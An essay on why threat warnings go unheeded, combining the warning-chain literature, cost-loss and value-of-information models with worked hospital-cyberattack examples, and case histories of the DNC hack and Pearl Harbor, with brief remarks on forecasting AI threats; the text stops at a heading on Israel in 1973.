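# Why warnings of threats go unanswered, and what this means for the value of AI threat forecasting

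## The steps from forecast to defensive action

Governments, companies and research groups try to forecast threats such as wars, epidemics, terrorist attacks and, more recently, harm from artificial intelligence. A forecast is a statement of how likely an event or a capability is by a given time. It becomes a warning when someone sends it to a person who could act on it, in order to prompt a decision. Proctor's *The Warning Renaissance* (2024), a monograph for the US National Intelligence University, traces the study of warning as a separate discipline to the Japanese attack on Pearl Harbor in 1941, and notes that intelligence officers rather than academics wrote most of the literature. Much of that literature is about warnings that nobody with power acted on in time.

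One such case is the theft of emails from the Democratic National Committee (DNC), which runs the US Democratic Party. Ikani (2025) reconstructs the sequence in *Beyond the Binary*. Hackers associated with Russian intelligence had broken into the DNC's computers by the summer of 2015. Dutch intelligence officers, who had had access to the hackers' network since 2014, told the US National Security Agency, which told the FBI. In September an FBI agent called the DNC switchboard and asked for the cybersecurity team. The DNC had no such team, so the operator put him through to the help desk. On a later call he reached an employee who doubted that he was from the FBI and wrote a short, unalarming memo. A second, much stronger warning, that a DNC computer was sending information to Russia, did not reach the leadership either. The DNC did not cooperate fully until June 2016. In July, days before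 the party's convention, WikiLeaks published 20,000 emails.

The warning-response gap is the shortfall or delay between a warning that reached a decision maker and defensive action adequate to it. The term comes from research on conflict prevention, where, according to Ikani, it refers to policymakers' tendency not to take early warnings seriously, let alone act on them. The first definition can be hard to apply. A message that stops at a help desk has not reached a decision maker, so on a strict reading the gap excludes most of the nine months the DNC lost. Deciding whether action was "adequate" also means judging what a reasonable defence would have been, and people usually do that after the event, when they know what happened.

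### From signal to working defence

Proctor describes a CIA study that uses the phrase "fragile chain of warning" for a process in which a break at any link can cause failure. Copple (2024), in *The Fallacy of Unambiguous Warning*, sets out Thomas Mahnken's four-part version: intelligence services detect or miss an enemy's action; analysts interpret it correctly or incorrectly; decision makers choose whether to act; and their action helps or does harm. For threats that require new equipment, staff or law, it is more useful to divide the chain into eight steps: signal, analysis, warning, receipt, belief, decision, resources and working defence. If each step succeeds 90 per cent of the time, independently of the others, the whole chain succeeds only 43 per cent of the time (0.9 to the eighth power). Real steps are not independent, but the calculation shows how the chain can fail often even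 when the people at every link are competent.

A signal is something observable that comes before the event, such as troops near a border. Sometimes there is no signal yet because nobody has decided to act. Proctor cites a 1992 task force that told the Director of Central Intelligence that foreign leaders often have not settled their intentions early in a crisis, which makes their decisions hard for analysts to anticipate. Adversaries also stage signals. Copple writes that Egypt held yearly exercises near the Suez Canal from the late 1960s, and Israeli analysts came to see massed troops there as routine.

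Analysis turns signals into a judgment, which can be wrong if it rests on an unexamined assumption. For a year before Iraq invaded Kuwait in 1990, US analysts repeatedly judged that Iraq was unlikely to start a war in the near term, because they assumed it needed several years to recover from its war with Iran. *Improving CIA Analytic Performance* (Davis, 2002) reports that analysts rarely examined this assumption because so many of them shared it.

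Analysts who have judged a threat correctly must then communicate that judgment. Meyer and Otto (2016), in *How to warn*, argue for distinguishing more clearly between signs and indications and actual warnings. The distinction matters in hindsight because a reader who finds the signs in an archive can easily mistake them for a warning that somebody gave. Recipients can also misunderstand a warning's wording. US agencies attach high, moderate or low confidence to their assessments, but Copple observes that officials outside intelligence often do not know how "moderate" differs from "high".

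The middle steps depend on the recipient. *Conflict Warnings as Persuasion Attempts* (Meyer, De Franco and Otto, 2019) examines why officials notice and accept some warnings but ignore others, disbelieve them or fail to act on them. These are three separate failures. Receipt fails when the warning never reaches anyone with authority, as at the DNC, or reaches them in a weakened form. Researchers at Leiden University note that assessments may lose urgency as they pass through an organisation.

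Officials can receive a warning and still not believe it. Before Russia annexed Crimea in March 2014, the foreign ministers of Poland and Sweden warned their colleagues in the Foreign Affairs Council, the European Union's highest forum for foreign policy decisions. Ikani writes that other Europeans regarded the two men as "Russia hawks" and discounted what they said. The French and German governments similarly doubted American warnings before the 2022 invasion of Ukraine, partly because of the false intelligence about Iraqi weapons two decades earlier. The head of Germany's foreign intelligence service was in Kyiv when the invasion began and had to leave by road.

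People who believe a warning may still not decide what to do about it. The Obama administration accepted the intelligence about Russian interference in the 2016 election, but a Senate committee that Ikani quotes concluded that officials debated courses of action "without truly taking one". A former US intelligence officer blames incentives in a 2026 opinion piece for The Cipher Brief, a national security publication. He argues that a policymaker who acts on a warning that comes to nothing faces visible, personal consequences, whereas the consequences of inaction are spread across predecessors, colleagues and the institution. He adds that usually no single office is responsible for turning a warning into preventive action.

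A decision to act then competes with others for resources. Davis counts national leaders' attention among the scarce ones, because attention given to a threat that never materialises is unavailable for one that does. Legal power is also a resource. An institution has a mandate to act if it has the authority, staff and money to order or carry out a defence without a new political decision. Even then, nobody is safer until the defence works, for example once reservists are at the border or engineers have repaired the software.

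Authors disagree about which step toward defensive action a warning must reach to count as a success. Ikani counts the American warnings about Ukraine as a full success because the Biden administration received and accepted them, although Russia invaded anyway. In *Born to warn*, an essay for KCSI, a centre for intelligence studies in London, Bjørn Grønning and Stig Stenslie of the Norwegian Intelligence School take a similar view. They consider even a conscious, informed decision to do nothing a sufficient response. Under the stricter view that Proctor's monograph describes as dominant in the literature, a warning succeeds only if it is convincing or detailed enough to make preventive action possible. The Cipher Brief's contributor calls the warnings about Ukraine a success but faults the response, because governments imposed their most consequential sanctions and substantially increased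 lethal aid only after Russian troops had crossed the border. A claim that warnings "usually fail" is therefore hard to interpret unless its author specifies what counts as success.

### Type A and Type B failure

Grønning and Stenslie also edited *Contemporary Intelligence Warning Cases* (2024), a collection of 16 case studies that treats warning as a joint effort between intelligence services and policymakers. According to Proctor's (2025) review, the editors divide failures into two types. In a Type A failure, the intelligence service fails to detect the threat or to communicate it. In a Type B failure, it does both, but policymakers do not act. This division limits analysts' responsibility for persuading policymakers. Henry Kissinger, as US national security adviser, reputedly told his intelligence officers that they had warned him but not convinced him. Under the editors' scheme, he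 would be responsible for a good part of that failure.

On the eight-step chain, Type A covers signal, analysis and warning, and Type B covers everything from belief onwards. Receipt comes between them and does not fit clearly into either type. The FBI detected the intrusion at the DNC and telephoned about it, but for months the people who could have acted did not know. The case resembles a Type B failure in that a warning was given, but it broke down before the belief step. Proctor's review similarly objects that some of the chapters do not state which type they describe and that some cases are open to argument.

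Ikani replaces the two types with three scales, grading each case's analysis, process and politics from complete failure to full success. On these scales, the handling of the 2016 interference was a full success in analysis, a significant failure in process and a middling result in politics. *Heed the warning* (Ikani, 2026) applies the same approach to NATO before the fall of Kabul in 2021, the invasion of Ukraine and the 2023 coup in Niger. In all three cases, the decisive shortfall was that NATO did not reconcile its members' differing views into a consensus it could act on. Neither Type A nor Type B fits that well, because some members believed the warnings but the alliance as a whole had not reached a judgement. The two types are still useful for a first sorting of cases, but a count of Type B cases does not measure anything more precise than that.

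### Strategic and tactical warning

A strategic warning is a warning that a kind of threat is growing. A tactical warning describes roughly what will happen, where and when. Both kinds of warning came before Russia's attack on Ukraine. American and British intelligence services warned their governments three months ahead, and Copple classes the field hospitals near the border on 19 February 2022, days before the first bombardment, as a tactical warning.

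Authors distinguish strategic from tactical warning in different ways. Proctor's monograph cites some who go by the recipient's rank, the nature of the threat or the resources available to meet it. Cynthia Grabo, who wrote the standard American handbook on warning, reserved "strategic" for the judgment that an enemy has decided, or probably decided, to use force. John Gentry and Joseph Gordon, historians of warning organisations, put strategic warning six months to two years ahead. Although Proctor would drop both terms, they are still useful for asking what actions a forecast can prompt, because the two kinds of warning call for different responses.

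Erik Dahl, a scholar of surprise attack, argues that detailed tactical warning, given to decision makers willing to listen, prevents attacks, rather than the more and better strategic warning that officials commonly ask for. None of the 16 cases in the Norwegian collection contradicts him, according to Proctor's review, but in one of them strategic warning also helped. Norwegian intelligence had warned in general terms that Russia was seeking sensitive technology by buying companies. Parliament responded by giving the government broad powers to intervene in activities that put national security at risk. Less than three years later, in March 2021, the government used those powers to stop the sale of Bergen Engines to a Russian-linked buyer. Without the earlier law, the government would have had less power to act on the specific warning about that sale.

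A 1996 working group on intelligence reform, which Davis quotes, proposed judging a warning system by whether the country was at an appropriate level of readiness, not by whether an attack surprised it. A country that is ready for a type of attack but doesn't expect a particular one is better off than a country that expects the attack but has nothing prepared.

### Lead time and response time

Lead time is the time between the warning and the event. A defence is ready before the event only if the response time, from the warning to a working defence, is shorter than the lead time.

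In an invented example, analysts warn a hospital authority that criminals will be able to mount a new kind of attack on its networks in 12 months. The authority needs two months to receive and accept the warning, three to decide, four to obtain money and staff, and six to install and test the defence. Its response time is 15 months, so the defence is three months late. If better forecasters had given the warning two months earlier, the defence would still be one month late, and the hospitals would still be unprotected against the first attacks. Four extra months of notice would put the defence in place with a month to spare. A standing fund and a reserve of trained staff would achieve the same result without a better forecast, by removing the four-month wait.

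Subtracting response time from warning time treats a month of earlier warning as equal to a month of faster response. In practice the two differ, because an earlier warning usually rests on thinner evidence. According to Davis, analysts who wait for proof that the enemy is at the gate warn too late, while those who predict a crisis without hard evidence may not persuade anyone. Suppose the hospital authority gets its warning 16 months ahead but takes three months longer to accept it because the evidence is weak. Its response time grows to 18 months, which cancels three of the four months the forecasters gained and leaves the defence two months late.

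Israel's experience in 1973 shows the same inequality measured in hours. Its plans assumed 48 hours of unmistakable warning, enough to call up the reserves and move them to the front. According to Copple, senior officers realised only on 5 October that Egypt was not holding another exercise, and the partial call-up began the next morning, the day the war started. The intelligence scholar James Wirtz calls this effect "diminishing returns". In Ikani's summary, even a warning that reaches the right people loses value past a certain point, because mobilising a defence takes time. Similarly, in a US Defense Department model that Proctor reproduces, the room for preventive decisions shrinks as a threat becomes more likely and less ambiguous. Copple concludes that military planners should stop basing plans on unambiguous warning and prepare to act on ambiguous warning.

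### Forecasts of AI threats

Some forecasts of AI threats come from independent evaluators such as METR, a non-profit that tests what AI models can do; government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute; panels such as those of the Forecasting Research Institute, which collects probabilities from experts and practised forecasters; and the companies that build the models. Those who could act on the forecasts are the developers, who can delay, restrict or secure a model; regulators, within the powers they have; operators of hospitals, power grids and banks, who can strengthen their own systems; and legislatures, which can grant powers and money. Most of the forecasters cannot order a defence, but developers can, and the same company may issue the forecast, receive it and bear the cost of acting on it. A developer can also withhold a model at once, while a legislature has to pass a law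 and then wait for someone to carry it out.

A forecast has value as information only if it changes what somebody does, and a more precise probability may change nothing if the institution that receives it cannot act. If most failures happen after the warning, money might do more if it were spent on speeding up the response than on improving the forecast.

Sources disagree about whether the main problem lies in the warnings or in the response to them. The Cipher Brief's contributor holds that "the bottleneck is rarely analytical", and Wirtz, in *The key to intelligence success*, calls the bridge between analysis and response the critical factor separating failure from success. Christoph Meyer began his research, which King's College London describes in *When and why are warnings about violent conflict heeded*, suspecting that the literature exaggerates how good the warnings were and underestimates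 how hard it is for decision makers to know whom to believe. He and Otto had already objected that work on the warning-response gap puts too much weight on political will and treats the warnings themselves as unproblematic. If they are right, some apparent failures to act began with warnings that gave recipients too little reason to act, and better forecasts would help.

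## What a warning is worth when response is uncertain

A planner who wants to protect against surprise can spend money on better forecasts or on a more dependable response. The planner can use decision theory to compare the two, at least in simple cases where one decision maker chooses between a few acts. The comparison starts from the value of information, the expected gain from deciding with a piece of information rather than without it.

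### The value of information

In a 1966 paper Ronald Howard, an engineer who helped to found the field of decision analysis, imagined a clairvoyant who could tell a company the lowest bid its rivals would make for a contract, and asked how much the company should pay to know. Five years earlier Raiffa and Schlaifer (1961), in *Applied Statistical Decision Theory*, had set out the general calculation for someone who can run an experiment before choosing an act. For every possible result z, the decision maker finds the act a with the highest expected utility, given what z implies about the true state of the world θ. The average of those best utilities, weighted by how likely each result is, is the expected utility of deciding with the information. Subtracting the expected utility of the best act chosen without it gives the value of the information:

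value of information = E_z[ max_a E(u(a, θ) | z) ] − max_a E(u(a, θ))

For a warning system, z is either a warning or silence, a is either defending or doing nothing, and θ is whether the attack comes. The utilities need not be measured in money. Raiffa and Schlaifer give the example of a clinic director who counts patients cured.

The value cannot fall below zero, because a decision maker can always ignore the result. It is zero if the same act is best whatever the result. The first term of the formula is then that act's expected utility averaged over all results, which equals its expected utility before anyone saw a result, so the two terms cancel. A town that should evacuate at any probability of flooding above 1 per cent gains nothing from learning whether the probability is 20 or 60 per cent.

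The textbook *Artificial Intelligence: foundations of computational agents*, in its section *The Value of Information and Control*, considers someone who must decide whether to check for smoke and whether to call the fire brigade, knowing only that there is a report of people leaving the building. Hearing the fire alarm would raise the expected utility of the best plan from −22.6 to −6.3. A device for detecting the alarm is therefore worth at most 16.3, so a relay that costs 20 is not worth buying. The example also shows that one source of information can make another worthless, because the best plan no longer includes checking for smoke once the person can hear the alarm.

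Two measures of this gain are in use, and they can give different rankings. Raiffa and Schlaifer used the increase in expected utility, and Howard used the highest price a decision maker should pay for the information. *On the Value of Information Across Decision Problems* gives an example in which two departments of an organisation share the same attitude to risk and each could buy information about its own gamble. Over a certain range of risk tolerance, the utility measure ranks one department's information higher and the price measure ranks the other's higher. The two measures always agree across departments only if the organisation is risk-neutral. The calculations below assume risk neutrality, so a loss of 100 counts exactly ten times as much as a loss of 10.

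### Acting when the probability exceeds C/L

Meteorologists have long used a simpler version of this calculation, the cost-loss model. Protection costs C whether or not a storm comes, and an unprotected user loses L if it does. If the probability of a storm is p, going unprotected costs pL on average, so protection pays when p exceeds C/L. *Predictability and economic value*, a paper by Richardson from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, lists researchers' estimates of C/L for real users: 0.02 to 0.05 for orchard owners, 0.01 to 0.12 for loading fuel on aircraft, and 0.125 for gritting roads in winter. These users should therefore act even when the probability of bad weather is fairly low.

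The same forecast can be valuable to one user and worthless to another. Richardson calculated the value of five-day rain forecasts for the northern hemisphere outside the tropics in the winter of 2001–02. A yes-or-no forecast was worth up to 40 per cent as much as a perfect one to users with a C/L near 0.3. Users with a C/L below 0.2 or above 0.6 gained nothing from it, because they did at least as well by always or never protecting themselves. A forecaster who issues only a yes-or-no warning sets one threshold for all recipients, and so in effect guesses their costs. When users received a probability instead, and each applied their own C/L as the threshold, all of them gained more and the forecasts helped a much wider range of users.

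### A response rate that falls as false alarms rise

The cost-loss model gives the choice that users should make. *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited* (Roulston and Smith, 2004) adapts it to cover users who do not always make that choice. The paper begins with Aesop's shepherd boy. If six villagers each lose an hour's work worth $10 by running to the hillside, and a wolf would take three sheep worth $200 each, the ratio of cost to loss (C/L) is 60/600, or 0.1. The boy should therefore cry wolf whenever he thinks the chance of a wolf is above 10 per cent. As many as 90 per cent of his warnings could then be false, but in the fable the villagers stop coming after two or three false alarms.

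To represent such villagers, Roulston and Smith add a response rate, q (they call it the compliance rate), which is the probability that protective action follows a warning. The expected cost after a warning is qC + (1 − q)pL. If q is the same at every warning threshold, the best threshold is still C/L, because a warning that half the recipients ignore is still worth issuing for the other half. The best threshold changes when q depends on the false alarm ratio, which is the share of warnings not followed by an event.

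For an exact answer, Roulston and Smith assume that the forecast probabilities are reliable and spread evenly between 0 and 1, and that q equals the warning threshold, here called w. A forecaster who warns at 30 per cent gets a response 30 per cent of the time, and one who warns only at 90 per cent gets a response 90 per cent of the time. Writing c for C/L, the expected cost per unit of potential loss is

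J = 1/2 + wc(1 − w) − w(1 − w²)/2

The 1/2 is the expected loss if nobody ever acts, the middle term is the cost of protection, and the last term is the loss that protection averts. When c is very small, the middle term almost disappears and the best threshold maximises w − w³. The derivative, 1 − 3w², is zero at w = 1/√3, or about 58 per cent. Higher costs raise the best threshold only slowly, to 59 per cent at a C/L of 0.1 and 67 per cent at 0.5. The table gives the results for several thresholds when protection costs almost nothing.

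| Warning threshold | False alarm ratio | Response rate | Share of events with a warning | Share of expected loss averted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 49.5% | 1% | almost 100% | 1% |
| 30% | 35% | 30% | 91% | 27% |
| 58% | 21% | 58% | 66% | 38% |
| 80% | 10% | 80% | 36% | 29% |
| 95% | 2.5% | 95% | 10% | 9% |

In the standard model, the only downside of an extra warning on weak evidence is the expense of the protection it prompts. In Roulston and Smith's version, an extra warning also lowers the response to every other warning, including those the forecaster is nearly certain about. Lowering the threshold from 58 to 30 per cent raises the share of events with a warning from 66 to 91 per cent, but response falls by almost half, so people avert less of the loss. If C/L is very small and the threshold is set equal to it, nearly every event has a warning but almost nobody responds, which is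 why the best threshold is so far above C/L.

Both assumptions behind the 58 per cent are strong. Evenly spread probabilities imply an event that happens half the time, which is not true of surprise attacks or pandemics. Because the false alarm ratio in this model is (1 − w)/2, setting q equal to w means that response falls by two percentage points for every one-point rise in that ratio, until nobody responds when half the warnings are false. How strongly real recipients react to false alarms has to be measured, and Roulston and Smith call the relationship poorly understood.

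Roulston and Smith therefore try a second model, in which high forecast probabilities are rare and users vary in their tolerance of false alarms. With a C/L of 0.01, fairly common events and mildly intolerant users, the best threshold is about 30 per cent, and using it instead of 1 per cent cuts the expected cost by more than half. For rare events and very intolerant users, the saving is below 5 per cent, because those users respond only to near-certain forecasts, which are rare. The UK Met Office used a threshold of 60 per cent for early warnings of severe weather. They suggest that imperfect compliance might justify this threshold, though on their own figures the benefit would be small if such weather is rare. The case for warning less often is therefore weakest for rare events, which are the subject of most of the literature on surprise.

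More frequent warnings can suit users who fear a ruinous total loss more than a high average one, as Stephenson (2025) shows in *The Economic Value of Forecasts in Reducing Extreme Total Losses*. In his example, the event happens on one day in 30 and C/L is 0.1. Average losses are lowest when the false alarm rate, the share of non-events for which the forecaster gave a warning, is 8 per cent. Very large losses, measured by a high quantile of the monthly total, are lowest when the rate is 23 per cent. However, Stephenson assumes that users act on every warning. If users stop listening after a few false alarms, the extra warnings meant to protect them from ruin could also lead them to ignore later ones.

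Even users who don't particularly dislike false alarms may get less from a forecast than the standard model implies. *What is the true value of forecasts?* (2009) models people who do not know how good a forecast is and learn from experience whether to use it. They get less value from it than a fully informed user would, and the gap is largest when the cost-loss ratio and the forecast's skill are both moderate.

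Roulston and Smith advise forecasters to publish probabilities and leave the threshold to users, so that nobody has to shade a forecast to manage the audience's reaction. Someone still has to decide how high a probability warrants action.

### A worked example

Suppose a hospital group faces a 10 per cent chance each year of a serious attack on its computer networks, which would cost it 100 units. A temporary defence costs 10 units a year and averts 80 per cent of the loss. An outside service gives warnings. Its hit rate, the share of attacks that it warns of, is 60 per cent, and its false alarm rate is 10 per cent. Stephenson's formula for expected loss, extended to allow for an imperfect defence and an uncertain response, gives the average yearly value of the warnings compared with never acting:

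value = q[pHeL − (pH + (1 − p)F)C]

Here p is the probability of an attack, H the hit rate, F the false alarm rate, e the share of the loss that the defence averts, L the loss, C the cost of defending and q the response rate. The first term in the brackets is the loss averted, 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.8 × 100 = 4.8. The second is the cost of defending after every warning, true or false, which is 1.5 because warnings come in 15 per cent of years. The difference, 3.3, is what the warnings would be worth if the hospital group always responded.

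| | Response rate 0.25 | Response rate 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Present system | 0.825 | 2.97 |
| Hit rate raised from 0.6 to 0.9 | 1.35 | 4.86 |
| Response rate raised (to 0.5; to 1) | 1.65 | 3.30 |
| Perfect forecasts (H = 1, F = 0) | 1.75 | 6.30 |

If the group responds to a quarter of warnings, doubling the response rate adds 0.825, while raising the hit rate to 90 per cent adds 0.525. If it already responds to nine in ten, the better hit rate adds 1.89, while responding every time adds only 0.33. Accuracy and response multiply each other, so improving one is worth more when the other is high. When the group responds to a quarter of warnings, even perfect forecasts are worth little more than the present ones would be if it responded to half.

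The value of q at which the order changes depends on the size of the improvements. Each percentage point added to q is worth 0.033, regardless of q. Each point added to H is worth 0.07 times q, because a hit averts nothing unless somebody acts on it. The two are equal when q is about 0.47. Below that, a point of response is worth more than a point of accuracy, and above it the reverse. A planner would still need to know how much each point costs.

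The example also treats accuracy and response as separate, but in practice one can affect the other. Raising the hit rate to 0.9 without adding false alarms lowers the false alarm ratio from 60 to 50 per cent, which may make managers more willing to respond. But forecasters can also raise the hit rate by warning more readily. If doing so triples the false alarm rate to 30 per cent, three warnings in four are false and the figure in brackets is 3.6, hardly more than before. The group would then be worse off than before if the response rate fell from 25 per cent to below 23 per cent.

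### When a permanent defence is better

Suppose now that the defence costs 5 units a year instead of 10. Keeping it in place every year averts 8 units of expected loss, so it is worth a net 3 units. The warning system is worth 4.05 times q, so the permanent defence is better unless the group responds to more than about 74 per cent of warnings. Even with perfect forecasts, the warnings would be worth 7.5 times q, and the permanent defence would still be better at any response rate below 40 per cent.

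The figure of 3 holds only if managers keep paying for the defence and it keeps working. If the defence has only an even chance of still being in place in any year, its value falls to 1.5, and the warning system is better at any response rate above 37 per cent. A permanent defence needs fewer decisions than a warning system, but people must still keep supporting it in years when nothing happens.

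At this lower cost, the best choice without any forecast is to defend every year, which is worth 3. Warnings raise that to 4.05 if the group always responds, so the value of the information, strictly defined, is only 1.05. This is the money saved by standing down in years without a warning. The group could collect this saving by keeping the defence on by default and relaxing it only after an all-clear. If managers acted on the all-clear with probability q, this arrangement would be worth 3 + 1.05q, which is more than 4.05q at any response rate below 1. When managers ignored an all-clear, the group would spend some money on unneeded protection, but its hospitals would still be defended.

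### Useless warnings and ignored warnings

People who ignore a warning are sometimes right to. Suppose the chance of an attack is 1 per cent a year, the defence costs 10, and the warning service has the same hit and false alarm rates as before. After a warning, the probability of an attack is 5.7 per cent, but defending is worthwhile only above 12.5 per cent (the cost of 10 divided by the 80 it would avert). The best choice is to do nothing whether or not a warning comes, so the warnings are worth nothing to the group. If managers obeyed every warning, they would lose 0.57 units a year on average, so making them more likely to respond would increase the expected loss. With these hit and false alarm rates, the warnings are worth nothing whenever the yearly chance of an attack is below about 2.3 per cent.

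When the chance of an attack is 10 per cent, a warning raises it to 40 per cent and defending is clearly the better choice. Managers who never respond forgo 3.3 units a year. From outside, this looks the same as a case in which the warning does not change the best choice, since in both a warning arrived and nobody acted. In that case only a better forecast or a cheaper defence would help, whereas here the problem is the response. To tell the two apart, an investigator has to establish what a defence would have cost, how much loss it would have averted, and how probable the attack was given what people knew at the time, because the fact that it later happened does not settle the matter.

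The zero-value result also applies only to one decision maker with a fixed list of options. Other people may receive the same warning and have different costs. In the example with a 1 per cent chance of attack, a neighbouring hospital group that could get the same protection for 2 units should defend at any probability above 2.5 per cent. It would gain 0.27 units a year from the warnings that are worthless to the first group. The total value of a public forecast is the sum of its value to everyone who uses it, and those users may not include the government department that paid for it.

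A warning can also lead someone to look for options that were not on the list. Raiffa and Schlaifer acknowledge that their method begins only after the decision maker has intuitively picked out the courses of action worth considering. If the only defence in the earlier example, with its 10 per cent chance of attack, costs 50 units, a warning that raises the probability to 40 per cent would not justify it, because the expected saving is 32. But if an engineer responds to the warnings by developing an equally good defence for 10 units, the warnings become worth up to 3.3 a year, even though a calculation made before the engineer started work would have valued them at zero.

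The textbook definition counts the effect of information on later decisions as well as on the present one. A warning that changes nothing this year may help win a vote next year, as Norwegian intelligence's general warnings did before the Bergen Engines case. A model with a single decision maker leaves out how warnings gradually build support among legislators, officials and voters. This support is a real benefit, but forecasters can claim it for almost any ignored warning. The claim is more credible if they can name the later decision, the person who will make it and what that person would otherwise do.

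The lecture slides *Sequential Decisions* state the theorem that if you can postpone a final decision without losing anything, and observe evidence that might change it, postponing is strictly better. Delay after a warning seldom meets the condition that nothing is lost. After a warning that puts the chance of an attack at 40 per cent, defending immediately for 10 units is worth 0.4 × 80 − 10 = 22. Waiting until the group knows for certain whether the attack is coming would be worth 0.4 × (80 − 10) = 28 if the defence still worked equally well. If a rushed defence averts only 50 units, waiting is worth 0.4 × (50 − 10) = 16, and the group should have acted on the ambiguous warning.

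Information can even do harm when other people react to it. The argument that its value is never negative assumes that the recipient can ignore it, but ignoring a warning doesn't protect the recipient if an opponent or partner reacts to it. An attacker who learns that the hospital group has been warned may attack sooner or choose another target. A public forecast can also prevent a useful agreement. Suppose criminals will attack exactly one of two hospitals, each equally likely, and neither can defend itself. A loss of 100 would bankrupt either hospital, but both could survive a loss of 50, so they would agree in advance to share the damage. If an accurate forecast names the target before they sign, the other hospital has no reason to sign, and the target goes bankrupt. Before seeing the forecast, both hospitals would have preferred that nobody publish it.

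## Inquiries into the attacks of 1941, 1973, 2001 and 2023

Governments have investigated a few surprise attacks in enough detail to trace a warning from office to office. Four of these attacks supply many of the examples in the literature on warning: Japan's attack on Pearl Harbor in 1941, the Egyptian and Syrian attack on Israel in 1973, al-Qaeda's attacks on the United States in 2001 and Hamas's attack on Israel in 2023. The investigations only partly support the view, often found in that literature, that in all four cases a warning existed and nobody acted. In each case, some of the problems arose before anyone with authority had a warning specific enough to act on.

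### Pearl Harbor, 7 December 1941

American officers had considered a Japanese air raid on Hawaii long before it happened. On 17 June 1940 the War Department ordered General Charles Herron, the Army commander there, to put his whole defence on alert against a possible trans-Pacific raid. The full alert lasted about a month, and no raid came. In early 1941 the Secretary of the Navy wrote a letter, quoted in Time's *How Pearl Harbor Happened*, that ranked air attack first among the dangers to Pearl Harbor and called the defences against it unsatisfactory. The Central Intelligence Group's *Intelligence at Pearl Harbor* (1946), a summary of a congressional inquiry, adds two warnings from Hawaii. In February Admiral Husband Kimmel, who commanded the Pacific Fleet, wrote that a surprise attack was possible. In March two air defence commanders described an attack that would come without warning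 from American intelligence.

General Walter Short had by then replaced Herron. In late July Washington told him that economic sanctions against Japan were about to begin and advised "appropriate precautionary measures". According to *The Pearl Harbor Attack*, a chapter of the US Army's official history, Short ordered a full alert, and his chief of staff told the local press that it was ten days of manoeuvres. On 16 October the Navy warned its commanders that Japan might soon use force. The Army staff disagreed and told Short that no abrupt change in Japanese policy appeared imminent, so he only asked his guards to be unusually careful.

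On 27 November the Navy sent Kimmel a message that began "This despatch is to be considered a war warning" (full text in Bradsher 2018, *Prologue to Pearl Harbor*). The Navy expected Japan to attack within days and listed the Philippines, Thailand, the Kra Peninsula and possibly Borneo as targets, but not Hawaii. The Army told Short that hostile action was possible at any moment and directed him to carry out reconnaissance and any other measures he thought necessary, without alarming civilians or revealing his intentions. Staff officers had drafted the Army's message for the commander in the Philippines and changed it only slightly for Hawaii, where long-range reconnaissance was the Navy's job and the public could see almost any military preparation.

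Within half an hour Short reported that he had alerted his command "to prevent sabotage". This was the lowest of three alert levels. The next level would have readied the anti-aircraft guns. Short later testified that it would also have seriously disrupted training, that he feared sabotage most and that he had no information about an attack from outside. That morning he had heard Kimmel ask his war plans officer about the chances of a surprise raid on Oahu, the island where Pearl Harbor lies, and the officer had answered "none". Kimmel had about fifty long-range patrol planes, but decided to prepare them for war rather than wear them out on partial searches.

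Nobody in Washington questioned Short's reply. In the Department of Defense's *Advancement of Rear Admiral Kimmel and Major General Short* (1995), Under Secretary Edwin Dorn concluded that the commanders in Hawaii apparently expected Washington to tell them if they became a target, while Washington assumed that the war warning had made them more vigilant and did not check what they were doing.

More signs arrived in the week before the attack. On 2 December Kimmel learned that naval intelligence had no reliable information on four Japanese aircraft carriers. He accepted an estimate that they were probably in home waters and did not tell Short. On the evening of 6 December Short saw an FBI transcript of a telephone call in which someone in Japan asked a Honolulu resident about aircraft, searchlights and ships. Short and his intelligence chief told the officer who brought it that he was perhaps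 "too intelligence conscious".

The next morning a destroyer and a patrol plane sank a small submarine off the harbour before 6:45, and the report reached the naval watch officer at 7:12. Copple recounts that at 7:02 radar operators saw aircraft approaching, about 130 miles away. The lieutenant on duty thought they were American bombers arriving from the mainland and told the operators to disregard them.

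The attack began shortly before 8:00. Even if the lieutenant had recognised the aircraft, he would have had less than an hour. Short's fighters were on four hours' notice, the Army kept its anti-aircraft ammunition some distance from the guns, and Dorn estimated that the fleet would have needed several hours to leave through the narrow channel. Because of earlier decisions, the forces needed more time to respond than radar could provide.

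Kimmel and Short received a warning, believed that war was coming and took precautions, but against the wrong form of attack. Short had taken warnings seriously before, ordering a full alert in July on a milder message. The order of June 1940 had specified the danger and required Herron to alert his whole defence, while the message of November 1941 left Short to decide what the danger was.

### Wohlstetter's argument about signals and noise

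*Pearl Harbor*, a 1962 book by the RAND Corporation historian Roberta Wohlstetter, gives the best-known explanation of the failure. It is based largely on the congressional inquiry's published evidence. Wohlstetter called evidence pointing to a particular danger a signal, and the mass of irrelevant or contradictory evidence around it noise. In her account, several agencies each held part of the relevant information. Bureaucracy slowed some of it, secrecy kept some of it from people who needed it, and signs of Japanese moves elsewhere obscured the rest. The signals look clear in retrospect because readers now know which ones to pick out.

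Much of this noise was accurate. On 28 November President Roosevelt and his advisers discussed a Japanese force of about 25,000 men heading south by sea. Military intelligence had listed its possible targets, and Roosevelt added Rangoon in Burma. Japan did attack Southeast Asia at the same time as Hawaii, but the officials' attention to the southern operation made the attack on Hawaii harder to see coming.

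A second example is an intercepted message of 15 November, in which Tokyo asked its agents in Honolulu to report on the ships in the harbour at least twice a week. American linguists did not translate it until 3 December. The congressional committee thought that officers in Washington should have sent it to Hawaii. But no senior officer in Washington had considered it as important as it later seemed, and the Japanese were also gathering information about naval installations at Seattle, San Diego, Panama and Manila.

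The historian David Kahn disagreed with Wohlstetter's diagnosis. He pointed out that no Japanese message the Americans had read before the attack mentioned a raid on Pearl Harbor, and concluded that the problem was too few signals rather than too much noise. If he is right, breaking more of Japan's naval codes might have helped more than any improvement in analysis. The committee's record partly supports both of them, because in an intercept that nobody translated in time, Tokyo asked directly about certain defences of the fleet.

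Wohlstetter's advice does not depend on who is right about this. She concluded that a country cannot count on strategic warning, so its defences must work without it. She also recommended preparing responses suited to ambiguous signals, including ones that may prove false. She added that a country in the nuclear age had to be able to respond to repeated false alarms without committing itself or its enemy to war.

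Short's three alert levels show why this is difficult. They were set in advance, but the two higher levels interfered so much with training that he was unwilling to order them on uncertain evidence. Dorn suggests that Kimmel could have taken a less demanding step for the fleet by posting cruisers and destroyers as lookouts to supplement a limited air patrol. Commanders can justify a less demanding defence on weaker evidence, so Wohlstetter's advice helps even if forecasts don't improve, provided someone designs that defence before the crisis.

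### Israel, 6 October 1973

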